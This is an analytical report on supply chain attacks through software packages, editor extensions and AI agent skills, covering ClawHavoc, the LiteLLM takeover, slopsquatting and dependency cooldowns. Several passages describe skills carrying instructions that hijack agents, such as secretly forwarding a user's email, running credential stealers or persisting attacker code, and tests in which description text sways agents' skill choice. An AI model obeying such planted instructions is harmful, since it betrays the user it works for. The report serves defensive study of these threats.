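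Numbers can also change as papers cite one another. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, counting republished copies separately. Guo and colleagues attribute the same count to the security company Snyk, while Wang and colleagues attribute a count of 1,467 "malicious payloads" to it.

### How the attacks compare

The table below compares what the records contain. The datasets use different categories, so small differences between percentages mean nothing.

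| | Packages | Extensions | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | 61% of the 2020 collection | 77 on Open VSX in one campaign (SC Media) | 85 of 157 imitated brands, all from one publisher (Liu and colleagues) |
| Takeovers | A minority on PyPI, but they reach existing users | Four established extensions in January 2026 (The Hacker News) | No separate count |
| What starts the attack | Installation, in 56% of the 2020 collection | Often the editor starting up | Often a fake setup step, in 607 of 703 (Guo and colleagues) |
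| Theft of data or credentials | Main aim of over half the 2020 collection | System details, in the 77 look-alikes | 359 of 400 (Wang and colleagues) |
| Delivery of further malware | About a third of the 2020 collection | The four takeovers | 609 of 703 (Guo and colleagues) |
| Instructions that turn the agent against its user | No separate count | No separate count | 16 of 157 (Liu and colleagues); 26 of 400 (Wang and colleagues); 12 of 703 (Guo and colleagues) |

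Data theft makes up 90% of the MalSkills dataset, while malware delivery makes up 87% of MalSkillBench. Much of this difference probably comes from how the two datasets label skills. A typical skill in MalSkillBench tells the user to install a required helper program, which is malware that steals passwords or cryptocurrency. MalSkillBench classes this as delivery, but MalSkills has no such category, and a reviewer could reasonably class it as theft. A third collection, in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), classes 34 of 82 hidden malicious skills as malicious installers.

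Most of these attacks resemble those already seen in malicious packages. Guo and colleagues found a skill called math-calculator whose script matched the code of a malicious PyPI package almost line for line. Both opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's machine, and only the address they connected to differed. The package ran this code during setup, while the skill ran it when an agent started a calculation.

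A smaller group of attacks works through the agent itself. Liu and colleagues describe an email skill with instructions for the agent to copy every message to the attacker's address without asking or telling the user. The attack needed no malicious program because the skill was already meant to send email. Another skill in MalSkillBench changed the agent's settings so that every later session would download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

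Malicious packages and extensions can attack an agent's goals and instructions if they reach a machine where an agent is already installed. In August 2025, malicious versions of the npm package Nx prompted AI coding tools on victims' computers to search for secrets. A month earlier, somebody had slipped instructions to delete files into Amazon's Q extension for Visual Studio Code. Guo and colleagues argue that such attacks have no counterpart among packages, which is too strong given these cases. Skills make the attacks easier because an agent routinely reads their text.

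The share of malicious skills that hijack the agent depends heavily on whether the largest publisher is included. Liu and colleagues sort 110 of their 157 skills into a group that mainly steals data and 16, about a tenth, into one that hijacks the agent. Nearly all of the largest publisher's 85 brand imitations are in the first group. Among the skills from other publishers, about a fifth hijack the agent.

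They found 84% of the individual flaws, their most quoted figure, in the skills' instruction files and only 8.5% in scripts. An instruction file can contain ordinary commands to download and run a program, so the 84% doesn't show that most attacks on skills rely on manipulative language. Only a third of the flaws were manipulative or deceptive instructions of the kind that packages rarely contain. One publisher also accounted for 370 of the 632 flaws.

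### Downloads, installs and victims

News reports often give the number of downloads, which readers may take for the number of victims. A download is a single request for a file, and many requests come from automated build servers and security scanners. Attackers can also use bots to raise the count and make a fake look popular. The count can also be too low, because a company may download a package once and share it internally with hundreds of developers. An install puts the item on a machine, but one person may install it several times. A victim is someone who was harmed because their machine ran the malicious version.

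After an attack on Open VSX in 2025, the Eclipse Foundation wrote in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that the widely reported 35,800 downloads overstated the number of people affected, because bots and other tricks for gaining visibility had inflated the count. The four extensions taken over in January 2026 had more than 22,000 downloads, but The Hacker News reports that all of these downloads came before the malicious releases. Some of those earlier users probably received the malware through automatic updates, though the download count doesn't show how many.

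The gap between installs and victims is probably wider for skills, including those behind the 1.7 million installs displayed during the July 2026 campaign. A malicious setup script in a package can run during installation, while an installed skill may sit unused for months until a task calls for it. The agent then has to follow the harmful instruction, and in the fake-helper attacks the user may also have to paste a command or run a file.

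### Attacks that nobody caught

Every dataset described here begins with something somebody noticed. The packages in the 2020 collection and the first skills in MalSkillBench had appeared in public reports. Liu and colleagues looked for patterns drawn partly from documented attacks. Wang and colleagues used their own tool, which they acknowledge tends to miss skills that persuade users through their documentation or send them elsewhere for a download. A technique that none of these methods covers would have a count of zero, however common it was.

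The records contain few attacks on agents, but they can't show why. Attackers may prefer code because it works more reliably. When Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills, 94.5% of those that attacked through code passed the check, compared with 75.8% of those that used only instructions. But scanners also miss attacks through instructions more often, so these attacks are less likely to enter a dataset.

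Registries have missed some attacks. Of the 400 malicious skills that Wang and colleagues confirmed, 262 were on three registries that already claimed to check for such skills, and nobody had publicly reported them. The number of attacks that both the registries and the researchers missed is unknown. The collections also go out of date quickly. Later in 2026, Liu and colleagues found 12.6 times as many skills as in their January snapshot.

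Average exposure times have the same bias. They leave out malicious versions that nobody has found, because those have no removal date, and these may be the versions that stay available longest. Averages from known attacks are therefore likely to be too short. The error is probably larger for skills than for popular packages, because more people have spent longer looking for malicious packages.

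## Do attackers follow popularity, and does fast uptake raise the harm?

People who blame rapid adoption for supply chain attacks often make two claims. One is that attackers watch which tools developers are rushing to install, then publish malware under those names. The other is that an attack does more damage when many people install new releases quickly. Either could be true without the other, since attackers might imitate every popular tool and infect almost nobody, or ignore popularity and still reach thousands of machines through a package that people update without checking the new version.

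### The fake DeepSeek packages

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became famous worldwide in January 2025 after releasing its R1 model. On January 29, nine days after the release, someone uploaded two packages named deepseeek and deepseekai to PyPI, using an account that was created in June 2023 and had no other activity. According to *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index*, PyPI quarantined both after Positive Technologies' scanner flagged them. One had been available for 29 minutes and the other for eight.

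In that time the packages had 222 downloads. Only 18 came through pip, Python's standard installer. Another 18 came from bandersnatch, a program that copies the registry to mirror sites, and the other 186 came from web browsers, scripts and unidentified tools. Many of the downloads probably didn't come from developers. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that new npm packages nobody wants typically get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day from mirrors and security scanners. If PyPI is similar, two packages could get close to 200 downloads without any victims.

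It is also unclear whether the uploader was a criminal. Positive Technologies says the packages stole environment variables, settings that often contain API keys and database passwords. OSV's *MAL-2025-1970* (2024), the public malware record for deepseeek, says the package sent out only basic details about the computer. It files the package under "PROBABLY_PENTEST", a label for uploads that look like security tests or research and could do little harm. OSV's *MAL-2025-1971* gives deepseekai the same label, which is too mild if the code did take environment variables. The two accounts also disagree about what triggered the code. Positive Technologies says it ran when someone used a command named after the package, while OSV says installing or importing the package was enough.

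The case does show that somebody reacted to DeepSeek's fame within days, but the name had attracted attackers earlier. GCVE's *mal-2024-12251* (2024) describes a package called deepseek-api, recorded in July 2024 and labelled clearly malicious. DeepSeek was then known mostly to people who worked with AI models, and they were presumably the attacker's targets.

### OpenClaw's growth and ClawHavoc

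The agent OpenClaw is a stronger case because the attacks on its users were plainly criminal. It spread very quickly in early 2026. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of its skills, reports that the project had gained more than 141,000 GitHub stars, which users give publicly to bookmark a project or show approval. OpenClaw's skill registry, ClawHub, grew with it.

Koi, a security company, examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 to a single campaign, which it called ClawHavoc. Most used a fake setup step to install malware. On Macs, the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. By February 16, ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

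The number of malicious skills therefore more than doubled, while their share fell from about 12% to about 8%. Attackers kept adding skills as the registry grew, but legitimate authors added them even faster, so a randomly chosen skill became somewhat less likely to be malicious. Anyone who claims that popularity attracts attackers should specify whether they mean the number of malicious skills or their share.

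Koi's total also conflicts with the result of *ClawdPwned*, which evaluated 2,556 ClawHub skills and found only 49 that were likely to be malicious, or about 2%. The audit used a different checklist, built around common weaknesses in AI applications, and some of its 49 have little to do with malware, such as one that helped users manipulate votes with several accounts. The two teams may also have collected their skills at different times. ClawHub contains many copies of the same skill, so a batch of copies that only one team collected could explain part of the gap.

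Only 29 of the ClawHavoc skills imitated ClawHub's own command-line tool, with names like "cllawhub". Most of the others didn't imitate any particular skill. Koi counted 111 that offered cryptocurrency tools, 57 for YouTube and 34 for the betting site Polymarket, often under one generic name with random letters added. The attackers chose a fashionable platform, then picked subjects that would appeal to many people or to people with cryptocurrency to steal.

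Popularity may not have drawn attackers to ClawHub, either. Wang and colleagues confirmed 230 malicious skills on ClawHub but only 25 on Skills Directory. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) reports about 64,000 skills on ClawHub and 36,000 on Skills Directory in May 2026. Size alone would not produce a ninefold difference in malicious skills. OpenClaw's sudden popularity might, but so might easy publishing or the access OpenClaw users give their agents.

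### How stars, rankings and descriptions steer choices

Developers use popularity as a shortcut when they can't judge a tool themselves. That would be reasonable if popular tools were reliably safer and popularity were hard to fake. *SkillsVote* (2026), which collected skills from GitHub on a very large scale, notes that names, descriptions and popularity don't show whether a skill is complete or will run. They are also weak evidence of security, and GitHub stars only weakly predict whether an MCP server is safe. OpenClaw's stars were for the agent, not for the thousands of skills that strangers wrote for it.

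Saha and colleagues tested how easily text could influence ClawHub's search results. They worked on their own computers with 100 real skills and a scoring formula modelled on ClawHub's:

score = word match + similarity of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The logarithm gives early downloads far more weight than later ones. The average skill in a random sample of 3,000 had 579 downloads, while the most popular of the 100 test skills had 41,665. The formula gives the average skill about 60% of the most popular skill's bonus, even though the latter has 72 times as many downloads. A new publisher who can arrange a few hundred downloads therefore gets most of that bonus, and attackers on Open VSX showed in 2025 that bots can supply the downloads.

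Even with only an average number of downloads, an attacker's skill with a short piece of added text beat the baseline in 74% of cases. In a second test, the altered skills started with no downloads and competed against the newest skills on ClawHub. They won 94% of comparisons at launch but only 40% after an hour of tracking downloads. Ranking skills by popularity therefore gives some protection, but little in the first minutes after a skill is published.

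Agents were just as easy to influence. Saha and colleagues gave an agent two skills that did the same thing and differed by one sentence in the description. Across four models, with 2,000 trials each, the agent chose the altered skill 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference. The models included GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini, which are now well behind the best available, and real agents choose among more than two skills. Newer models may be harder to sway, but the experiment provides no evidence that they are.

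A wrong choice of skill has consequences because little checking follows it. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) observes that once an agent picks a skill, the skill's output enters the agent's normal work with few further checks on why the agent picked it. Human users can at least notice an unfamiliar publisher. If an agent chooses and installs a skill on its own, the description may be the only thing that a person or agent reads before installation.

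### Names that nobody made famous

Many attackers don't use fashionable names. In August 2026, somebody published 40 npm packages whose names were misspellings of chalk, axios, lodash, react and other libraries that developers have used for years. Kundu, of the security company CloudSEK, describes them as imitations of some of the most-installed libraries on npm. This attack did follow popularity, but the libraries it imitated were not new, so warning developers about new tools would not have helped.

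Other attackers copy the names of private packages. In an attack called dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a public package with the same name as a company's private one, and a badly configured package manager may fetch the attacker's version. Microsoft (2026) found 33 npm packages of this kind in May 2026. These packages ran during installation and collected details of the developer's computer, and the attacker could later use a server to switch them to more harmful behaviour.

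AI has given attackers another source of package names. When a model writes code, it sometimes refers to a package that does not exist, and an attacker can register that name and wait for someone to install the package. Seth Larson of PyPI coined the word "slopsquatting" for this attack, and Andrew Nesbitt helped to spread it in April 2025, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

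Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often AI models name software packages that don't exist. Five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 each answered about 40,000 programming prompts. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same rate as for the best commercial models of 2024. All five models produced 104 of the same nonexistent names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models.

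Models seem to invent skill names much more often than package names. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers ask an agent to recommend a skill. According to Vaughan (2026), they found that across 15,000 prompts, models working alone invented skill names at an average rate of 36.0%, and agents at 36.9%. They counted a name as invented only if it was missing from every live registry and from GitHub. The package and skill studies used different prompts, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Skills are a newer format, so models have presumably seen far fewer real examples of them than of packages.

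Few attackers seem to register the package names that models invent. Churilov checked 2,282 invented names about six months after the models had produced them, and somebody had registered 25, or about 1%. At least one of these contained malware that npm later removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers also register such names to keep them from attackers. At least 23 other names that models suggested had hosted malware in the past. An attacker who registers a thousand invented names at random may still get somebody to install one.

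A campaign in August 2026 looked like an exception. Between August 4 and 6, attackers published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, describes the packages as exploiting names that AI invents. The original report, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, says only that the names "appear" to be either invented by AI or randomly generated. It lists 788 packages, while Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) counts 789, with 865 files in all because some packages had more than one version.

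Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) offers a simpler explanation. The attacker seems to have used a script to combine words such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (buy now, pay later) with other terms. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the campaign may have grown out of a dependency confusion campaign from April, and that the malware contains references to Russian financial companies, so the package names could be guesses at the names of those companies' private packages. None of these reports shows that a model suggested any of the names, and none mentions an agent installing one of the packages.

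The closest known case involves a harmless package. In October 2025, someone uploaded 47 AI-written skills to GitHub, and at least two told agents to run react-codeshift, an npm package that didn't exist. A model had apparently blended the names of two real tools. Others copied the skills, and the name had spread to 237 repositories by January 2026, when Eriksen registered it with an empty package. The package got about 74 downloads on the first day and one to four a day after that.

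Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills' instructions. That is plausible, because downloads of unwanted packages normally drop to zero. But a download log doesn't show whether an agent ran the command or a person pasted it, and a dozen downloads over five days is a small sample. So an agent has probably installed an invented package, but there is no confirmed case of an agent installing a malicious one. *AI-Driven PromptMink Malware Campaign* describes malware that entered a project through code partly written by Claude Opus, but the malicious package already existed on npm under the name the code used.

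### What would show that a launch attracts attackers

These cases show that attackers sometimes use a name soon after it becomes popular, but not that a launch causes attacks that would not have happened otherwise. The person who uploaded deepseeek might have imitated another company that week if DeepSeek had stayed obscure.

A better test would count malicious uploads per day that used a tool's name before and after its launch, and make the same count for similar tools that did not launch at that time. Suppose that uploads imitating the new tool rose from one a day to six, while those imitating the others rose from one to three. The launch would account for about three of the five extra uploads, and the other two would reflect a general rise in attacks. No published study appears to have done this for AI tools.

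Researchers would first need to check the dates in the existing records. OSV gives July 26, 2024 as the publication date for deepseek, six months before anyone uploaded it. OSV's *MAL-2025-4214* (2024), on a package called deepseek-fake, has the same date and time, so both dates probably come from an older entry for the whole group. A researcher who trusted them would place the fake packages before DeepSeek became famous and might conclude that the launch had no effect.

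Scanning creates a bias in the other direction. Security companies look harder at names in the news, so they may find more malware after a launch even if attackers upload no more than before. Researchers could correct for this by running the same scanner over every upload from before and after the launch, including files that registries later deleted. They would have to count campaigns as well as packages, so that ClawHavoc's 335 skills counted as one campaign.

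Churilov ran a similar test on invented names after a list of those that all five models invent was accidentally made public from April to November 2026. If publicity attracts attackers, they should have registered a larger share of the published names than of similar unpublished ones. Churilov specified the comparison before checking any registry, so the results could not influence the choice of test. In the main comparison, none of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished ones. The experiment was small and could reliably detect only a rise in the registration rate from 1% to about 10%. Few people may have seen the list, so the result is weak evidence about launches that make headlines.

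### The LiteLLM takeover

The claim that fast uptake raises the harm has better numbers behind it, mostly because of LiteLLM. The package dates only from 2023, but by March 2026 developers and automated systems were installing it 15 to 20 million times a week.

The attack began on March 19, when a group known as TeamPCP altered Trivy, a program that searches software for known vulnerabilities, so that it stole secrets from the build servers that ran it. HackerNoon reports that the group took over another security company's scanning tool and some Open VSX extensions on March 23. It also reports that LiteLLM's maintainers used Trivy in their automated builds, where the altered version exposed a token for publishing to PyPI.

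At 10:39 UTC on March 24, the attackers used the token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Neither had a matching release on GitHub. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, which many users don't need. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the malicious code, because that version contained a file that Python runs every time it starts.

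Both versions collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, settings files and cryptocurrency wallets. They sent this data to web addresses that imitated those of LiteLLM and Checkmarx, the security company whose tool the group had taken over the day before.

A programming mistake exposed the attack. The malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 started a new Python process, which ran the malware again and started another, until the machine ran out of resources. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, with discovering the attack. Warning others was difficult. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reported that hundreds of bots flooded the public GitHub discussion and that the project owner's account closed it, probably because the attackers controlled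 the account.

PyPI received 13 reports from users and quarantined both versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) advised anyone who had installed them to treat every credential on the machine as stolen. Some victims may never have chosen LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers often install it as a dependency. Users of the project's official container image were not affected, because it used a pinned version. The maintainers replaced their credentials, hired outside investigators and issued a clean version at the end of March. However, attackers took over LiteLLM again in October 2026.

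### Working out the exposure

The number of malicious downloads in a takeover is roughly the product of three things:

malicious downloads = installs per minute × minutes of exposure × share of installs that fetch the newest version

PyPI has published enough data to work out the last of these for LiteLLM. It puts the exposure time at 152 minutes and the malicious downloads at just over 119,000. Dividing the weekly installs by 10,080, the number of minutes in a week, gives a rate per minute.

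| Installs per week | Installs per minute | Expected installs in 152 minutes | Share that fetched malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 1,490 | 226,000 | 53% |
| About 17 million (PyPI's working figure) | 1,700 | 258,000 | 46% |
| 20 million | 1,980 | 302,000 | 39% |

According to PyPI, about 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs took whatever version was newest, without anyone deciding that it was safe. The true share may be towards the lower end, because March 24 was a Tuesday and build servers are probably busier on weekdays than the weekly average. InfoQ's figure of about 3 million downloads a day would give 38%.

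The exposure time is uncertain, although PyPI gives a precise figure. FutureSearch says that PyPI quarantined the packages at 11:25, after 46 minutes, while LiteLLM's maintainers say it took about 40. FutureSearch's analysis, which Willison (2026) credits to Daniel Hnyk, found 46,996 malicious downloads in those 46 minutes. But PyPI says it received the first report at about 11:58, 79 minutes after the upload, which is hard to reconcile with a quarantine at 11:25. PyPI runs the registry and wrote its account later, so its times deserve more trust. The conclusion doesn't depend much on which times are used. With FutureSearch's figures, the share is between 51% and 69%.

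Download counts still don't measure the number of victims. In FutureSearch's data, nearly a third of downloads were of version 1.82.7, which did nothing on machines that never loaded the proxy server. Many others must have gone to build servers that exist for only a few minutes. But these servers can hold publishing tokens, so a brief infection there may matter more than one on a laptop.

The formula multiplies its three parts, so halving any one of them halves the number of malicious downloads. A package with 15,000 installs a week, the same exposure time and users with the same habits would have had about 100 malicious downloads. Popularity therefore raised the damage in proportion to the number of installs, and faster uptake of new versions raised it too.

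Popularity can also shorten the exposure, because with more users, someone is more likely to notice the malware. The effect is hard to see in practice. The same campaign also hit the Telnyx package, which stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, 70 minutes longer than LiteLLM. But LiteLLM's malware crashed computers, which might explain the whole difference. Without that mistake, the malware could have run unnoticed for longer and reached far more machines.

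### New tools or established ones?

One objection to focusing on new tools is that established packages cause more harm when attackers take them over, because people already depend on them. The fake DeepSeek packages had 222 downloads, most of them probably not installs by developers, while the LiteLLM takeover had more than 500 times as many. A company that banned AI tools less than a month old would have avoided the fake DeepSeek packages, but the ban would not have protected it from the LiteLLM takeover.

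LiteLLM was itself a recently popular AI tool. Within three years of its first release, 2,337 other packages on PyPI depended on it, and FutureSearch found that 88% of them allowed the malicious versions to be installed. Its security had not kept up with its importance. Its maintainers still published it with a stored token, although PyPI had offered trusted publishing for as long as the package had existed. A slower rise might have given them, and the projects that depended on LiteLLM, more time to fix this.

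The reply is only partly convincing. Old projects use stored tokens too, and the attackers seem to have reached LiteLLM because it ran Trivy. There is no sign that they chose it for its popularity. Anyone who fetched the newest version at 11:00 that day got the same malware, whether they had used LiteLLM since 2023 or were trying it for the first time. The exposure sum is therefore much stronger evidence against fast updating than against fast adoption.

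Adopting new software and installing updates are still connected for agent tools. In September 2026, attackers took over packages belonging to MemOS, a system that gives AI agents a memory, including its plugin for OpenClaw. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reports that the malicious versions stole developers' secrets. OpenClaw had become widely known only the previous winter, so the plugin's users had probably adopted it recently and were now receiving updates. Google's threat researchers think AI is encouraging both habits. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports their view that faster AI-assisted programming has "likely" reduced the scrutiny developers give to outside packages, though they offer this as a judgement rather than a measurement.

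Registries could use their download logs to measure what share of each package's downloads go to a version published within the past hour or day. If this share is much higher for AI packages than for ordinary packages of similar size, a takeover of the same length will do more damage to users of AI packages. PyPI calculated the share for LiteLLM only after the attack, but it could do so for any package before an attack happens.

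## Does waiting before installing protect users of AI tools?

A cooldown reduces the share of installs that fetch the newest version, which is one of the three factors that determined how many people downloaded the malicious LiteLLM. When a developer asks for a package, the package manager gets a list of versions and their upload times from the registry, ignores every version younger than the cooldown, and installs the newest one that remains. If the cooldown is seven days and a release came out yesterday, the developer gets the release before it. In npm this is a date filter, and instructions from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, show a one-day cooldown appearing in npm's settings as a cutoff 24 hours in the past. Even a one-day cooldown would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM in March 2026, because PyPI ended the takeover in under three hours.

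The filter needs reliable upload times. npm has supplied them for years and PyPI since 2022, and Nesbitt observes that tools for such registries were the first to add cooldowns. Dates are less reliable for anything installed directly from a Git repository, as many skills are. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, calculates the age of shared build steps from the date of the underlying code change. A version prepared 100 days ago and released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day limit.

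### The evidence from packages

Woodruff's case for cooldowns rests on ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. In eight of them, the attackers had less than a week to infect users. *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) quotes Woodruff's calculation that a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one. The exception was the back door in xz, a compression tool used across Linux systems. It lasted five weeks, until someone noticed a computer running slowly.

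Ten famous attacks are a small sample, but later figures support the same conclusion. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that the malicious versions of axios, an npm package with over 100 million downloads a week, went undiscovered for about three hours. The malicious Nx packages of August 2025 were online for about four hours. OpenSSF says that most malicious packages enter the public OSV records within three days, and expects most to be caught in the first 24 hours. Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, recommends waiting eight days, based on detection dates from GitHub's advisory database and npm download figures. These figures exclude malware that nobody has found.

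Some published response times also leave out the time between a malicious package's upload and the first report of it, which can be long. PyPI handled 66% of 2025's malware reports within four hours of receiving them and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). In the LiteLLM case, PyPI took almost as long to act on the first report as users had taken to send it after the upload (PyPI, 2026).

How long to wait is still a matter of judgement. Datadog calculates that a 12-hour wait would have stopped both the axios and Nx attacks, but calls this an aggressive minimum and prefers a week. JFrog's *N-Day Hijack* describes a case in which even a week would have been too short. In March 2022, the developer of the npm package node-ipc added code that destroyed files on Russian and Belarusian computers, and nobody detected it for eight days.

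### Who waits now

The four package managers that AI developers are most likely to meet all support cooldowns, but only pnpm turns one on by default.

| Package manager | When the cooldown arrived | Default |
|---|---|---|
| pip | January 2026 with a fixed date; a rolling period came in version 26.1 | Off |
| uv | Rolling period since December 2025; fixed dates earlier | Off |
| npm | February 2026 | Off |
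| pnpm | September 2025 | One day, since version 11 |

By default, pnpm has a one-day limit on new versions but does not strictly enforce it, according to Kochan's *pnpm 11.0*. The release notes for pnpm 11.1.3 say that if the program still selects a version that is too new, it adds that version to a list of exceptions and continues. An established package has an older version to fall back on, but a look-alike uploaded an hour ago may have only one version, so the default could let it through.

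Many companies still install new releases quickly. Datadog found that half of the organizations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

The best data on voluntary adoption come from *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026). The study covered the 1,462 projects among GitHub's 10,000 most-starred that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of them, about 9%, added a cooldown. Seven days was by far the most common setting. Where the researchers could identify a motive, it nearly always involved security, and 43 projects added the cooldown because a security checking tool had warned them it was missing.

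None of the 135 projects gave up cooldowns altogether. Three removed them while investigating why Dependabot had stopped proposing updates, then put them back. Projects raised six settings from three or four days to seven and lowered none. So waiting seems tolerable to the people who chose it, although most had been doing it for only a few months. The study did not test whether the cooldowns had stopped any attacks.

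The 9% figure is already out of date. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced in July that Dependabot would wait three days before proposing any routine update, unless a project chose otherwise. The default covers projects whose maintainers have never thought about waiting to update, but it does not affect developers who install packages by hand.

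### Must somebody else be harmed first?

Paterson objects that a cooldown protects careful users at the expense of the people who install the malware first, while Woodruff replies that security companies find most of the malware. Past attacks support both of them. The malware in LiteLLM was discovered because a machine crashed, and the malware in xz because a machine ran slowly, so both discoveries depended on someone running the malicious version. The telnyx package, by contrast, was quarantined automatically after trusted reporters flagged it. Paterson also acknowledges that automated scanners are becoming good, partly because they can detect differences between the finished package and the published source code.

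One reader of Brockmeier's article called the moral objection ridiculous, because the same reasoning would forbid people from using "stable" software while others find the bugs in newer versions. That is a fair answer on the question of blame, but Paterson's practical point still holds where only victims find malware, because waiting would protect no one there if everyone did it.

insanitybit raises this problem about xz, asking whether slower adoption would have meant fewer victims or only a later discovery. The answer depends on how people find the malware. A scanner that reads each package on arrival will find it at the same moment whether a million people install it or nobody does. A crash needs somebody's computer. Datadog shares insanitybit's worry that attackers will learn to outwait cooldowns, and warns that code which doesn't run during installation takes longer to discover.

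Dependabot's new default makes it possible to test whether widespread waiting delays discovery. If it does, takeovers of npm packages should have taken longer to find after July 2026 than before. The comparison would be rough because scanners and attackers are also changing, but a large effect should be visible.

### How much do late fixes cost?

Willison (2025) considers delayed security fixes the only real argument against cooldowns, and suggests that developers address this by watching the release notes and security advisories of the packages they use. This is reasonable advice for someone with ten dependencies, but Datadog points out that modern JavaScript applications have hundreds or thousands, most of which their developers never see.

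*Original Sin of npm* (2026) finds that the median flaw in npm packages becomes public about 71 months after the first vulnerable version. Waiting a week to install the fix adds only 0.3% to that time, but it adds proportionally more risk, because the danger rises sharply once a fix is public and attackers can study it.

Another of Brockmeier's readers suggested considering how fast attackers can work through their targets. If attackers can test only 1% of websites a day, a site that applies the fix a week late has about a 7% chance of being attacked in the meantime. A week is far too long for flaws that allow attacks to spread by themselves, since some of these attacks reach every exposed machine within minutes.

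Exempting security fixes from the waiting period removes much of its downside. Dependabot exempts them from its cooldown and also switches off pnpm's cooldown for those updates, according to Nesbitt. pnpm's command for repairing known flaws adds each fixed version to the list of exceptions. But maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so tools can't identify the release as urgent. *YUL* (2026), a paper on coding agents, also points out that an update bot detects an outdated dependency only after the developer has uploaded the code, so the project can run on the old version until then. *YUL* calls a dependency stale whenever a project's settings don't fetch the latest release. By that definition, every cooldown creates stale dependencies, but many releases don't fix a security flaw.

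For ordinary packages, waiting a week before installing, with an exemption for announced fixes, looks like a good tradeoff. Software that faces the public internet also needs someone to watch for urgent fixes.

### Holding releases at the registry

In May 2026, npm gained a feature that resembles Paterson's upload queue. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that a maintainer can send a new version to a holding area, where nobody can install it until a human maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. A project can also restrict its automated build to submitting versions for approval, so an attacker who took over the build could submit malware but not release it.

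Unlike Paterson's proposal, staged publishing is optional, has no minimum wait, and requires a check only from the project's own maintainers. That check should work well against stolen credentials, but it does nothing against a look-alike package, because the attacker is the maintainer and can approve the release at once. Paterson's queue would hold that release too, giving outside scanners time to check it.

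Even without a queue, developers can protect the commands they run outside a project by setting a machine-wide cooldown. The AWS instructions show how to do this for npm. A machine-wide cooldown could be useful for MCP servers, which developers often start with a one-line command.

A compulsory queue can hold up developers who maintain several connected packages, a problem that cooldowns avoid. These developers may need to change one package before updating the next, so with a three-day queue, a change that passes through four packages in turn would take 12 days. Brockmeier's readers proposed releasing a version early to anyone who requests it by number. The experimental cooldown in Cargo, the Rust language's package manager, works this way, delaying only routine updates.

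### The Paperclip campaign

The evidence so far concerns packages. The most informative case for skills is the campaign behind the 1.7 million installs displayed in July 2026, because the same attacker also published packages on PyPI. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign almost day by day.

On July 2, someone using the GitHub name karli-paperclip copied the entire source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its genuine skills, into an account with a very similar name. By July 5 the copied skills were listed on skills.sh, a skill registry run by Vercel, and one already showed 2,264 installs. The skill files were harmless at that point. On July 6 the attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the project but did not change the skills.

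On July 11, the attacker changed the skills by adding the same setup guide to seven folders. Its instructions for agents installing Paperclip included downloading and running a program that stole the credentials it found on the machine. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and directed agents to the guide only when Paperclip was missing. The skills reached eighth place on the site's trending list the same day.

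They stayed online for another three weeks. Zenity noticed them late on August 1 while running a large batch of skills in a test environment for a conference talk. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The 1.7 million total combines the install counts of several skills from one project, each with nearly 300,000. If people usually installed the set together, the number of separate installs was probably closer to 300,000. The number of victims is unknown.

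The attacker had much less success on PyPI. The package browser-use-headless, which imitated another AI tool, appeared on July 13 and was discovered less than two hours later. Amazon's scanning service and the researcher Kamil Mańkowski reported it. The attacker tried again on July 20 with paperclip-ai, which Mańkowski reported within the hour.

| Malicious item | Registry | Time |
|---|---|---|
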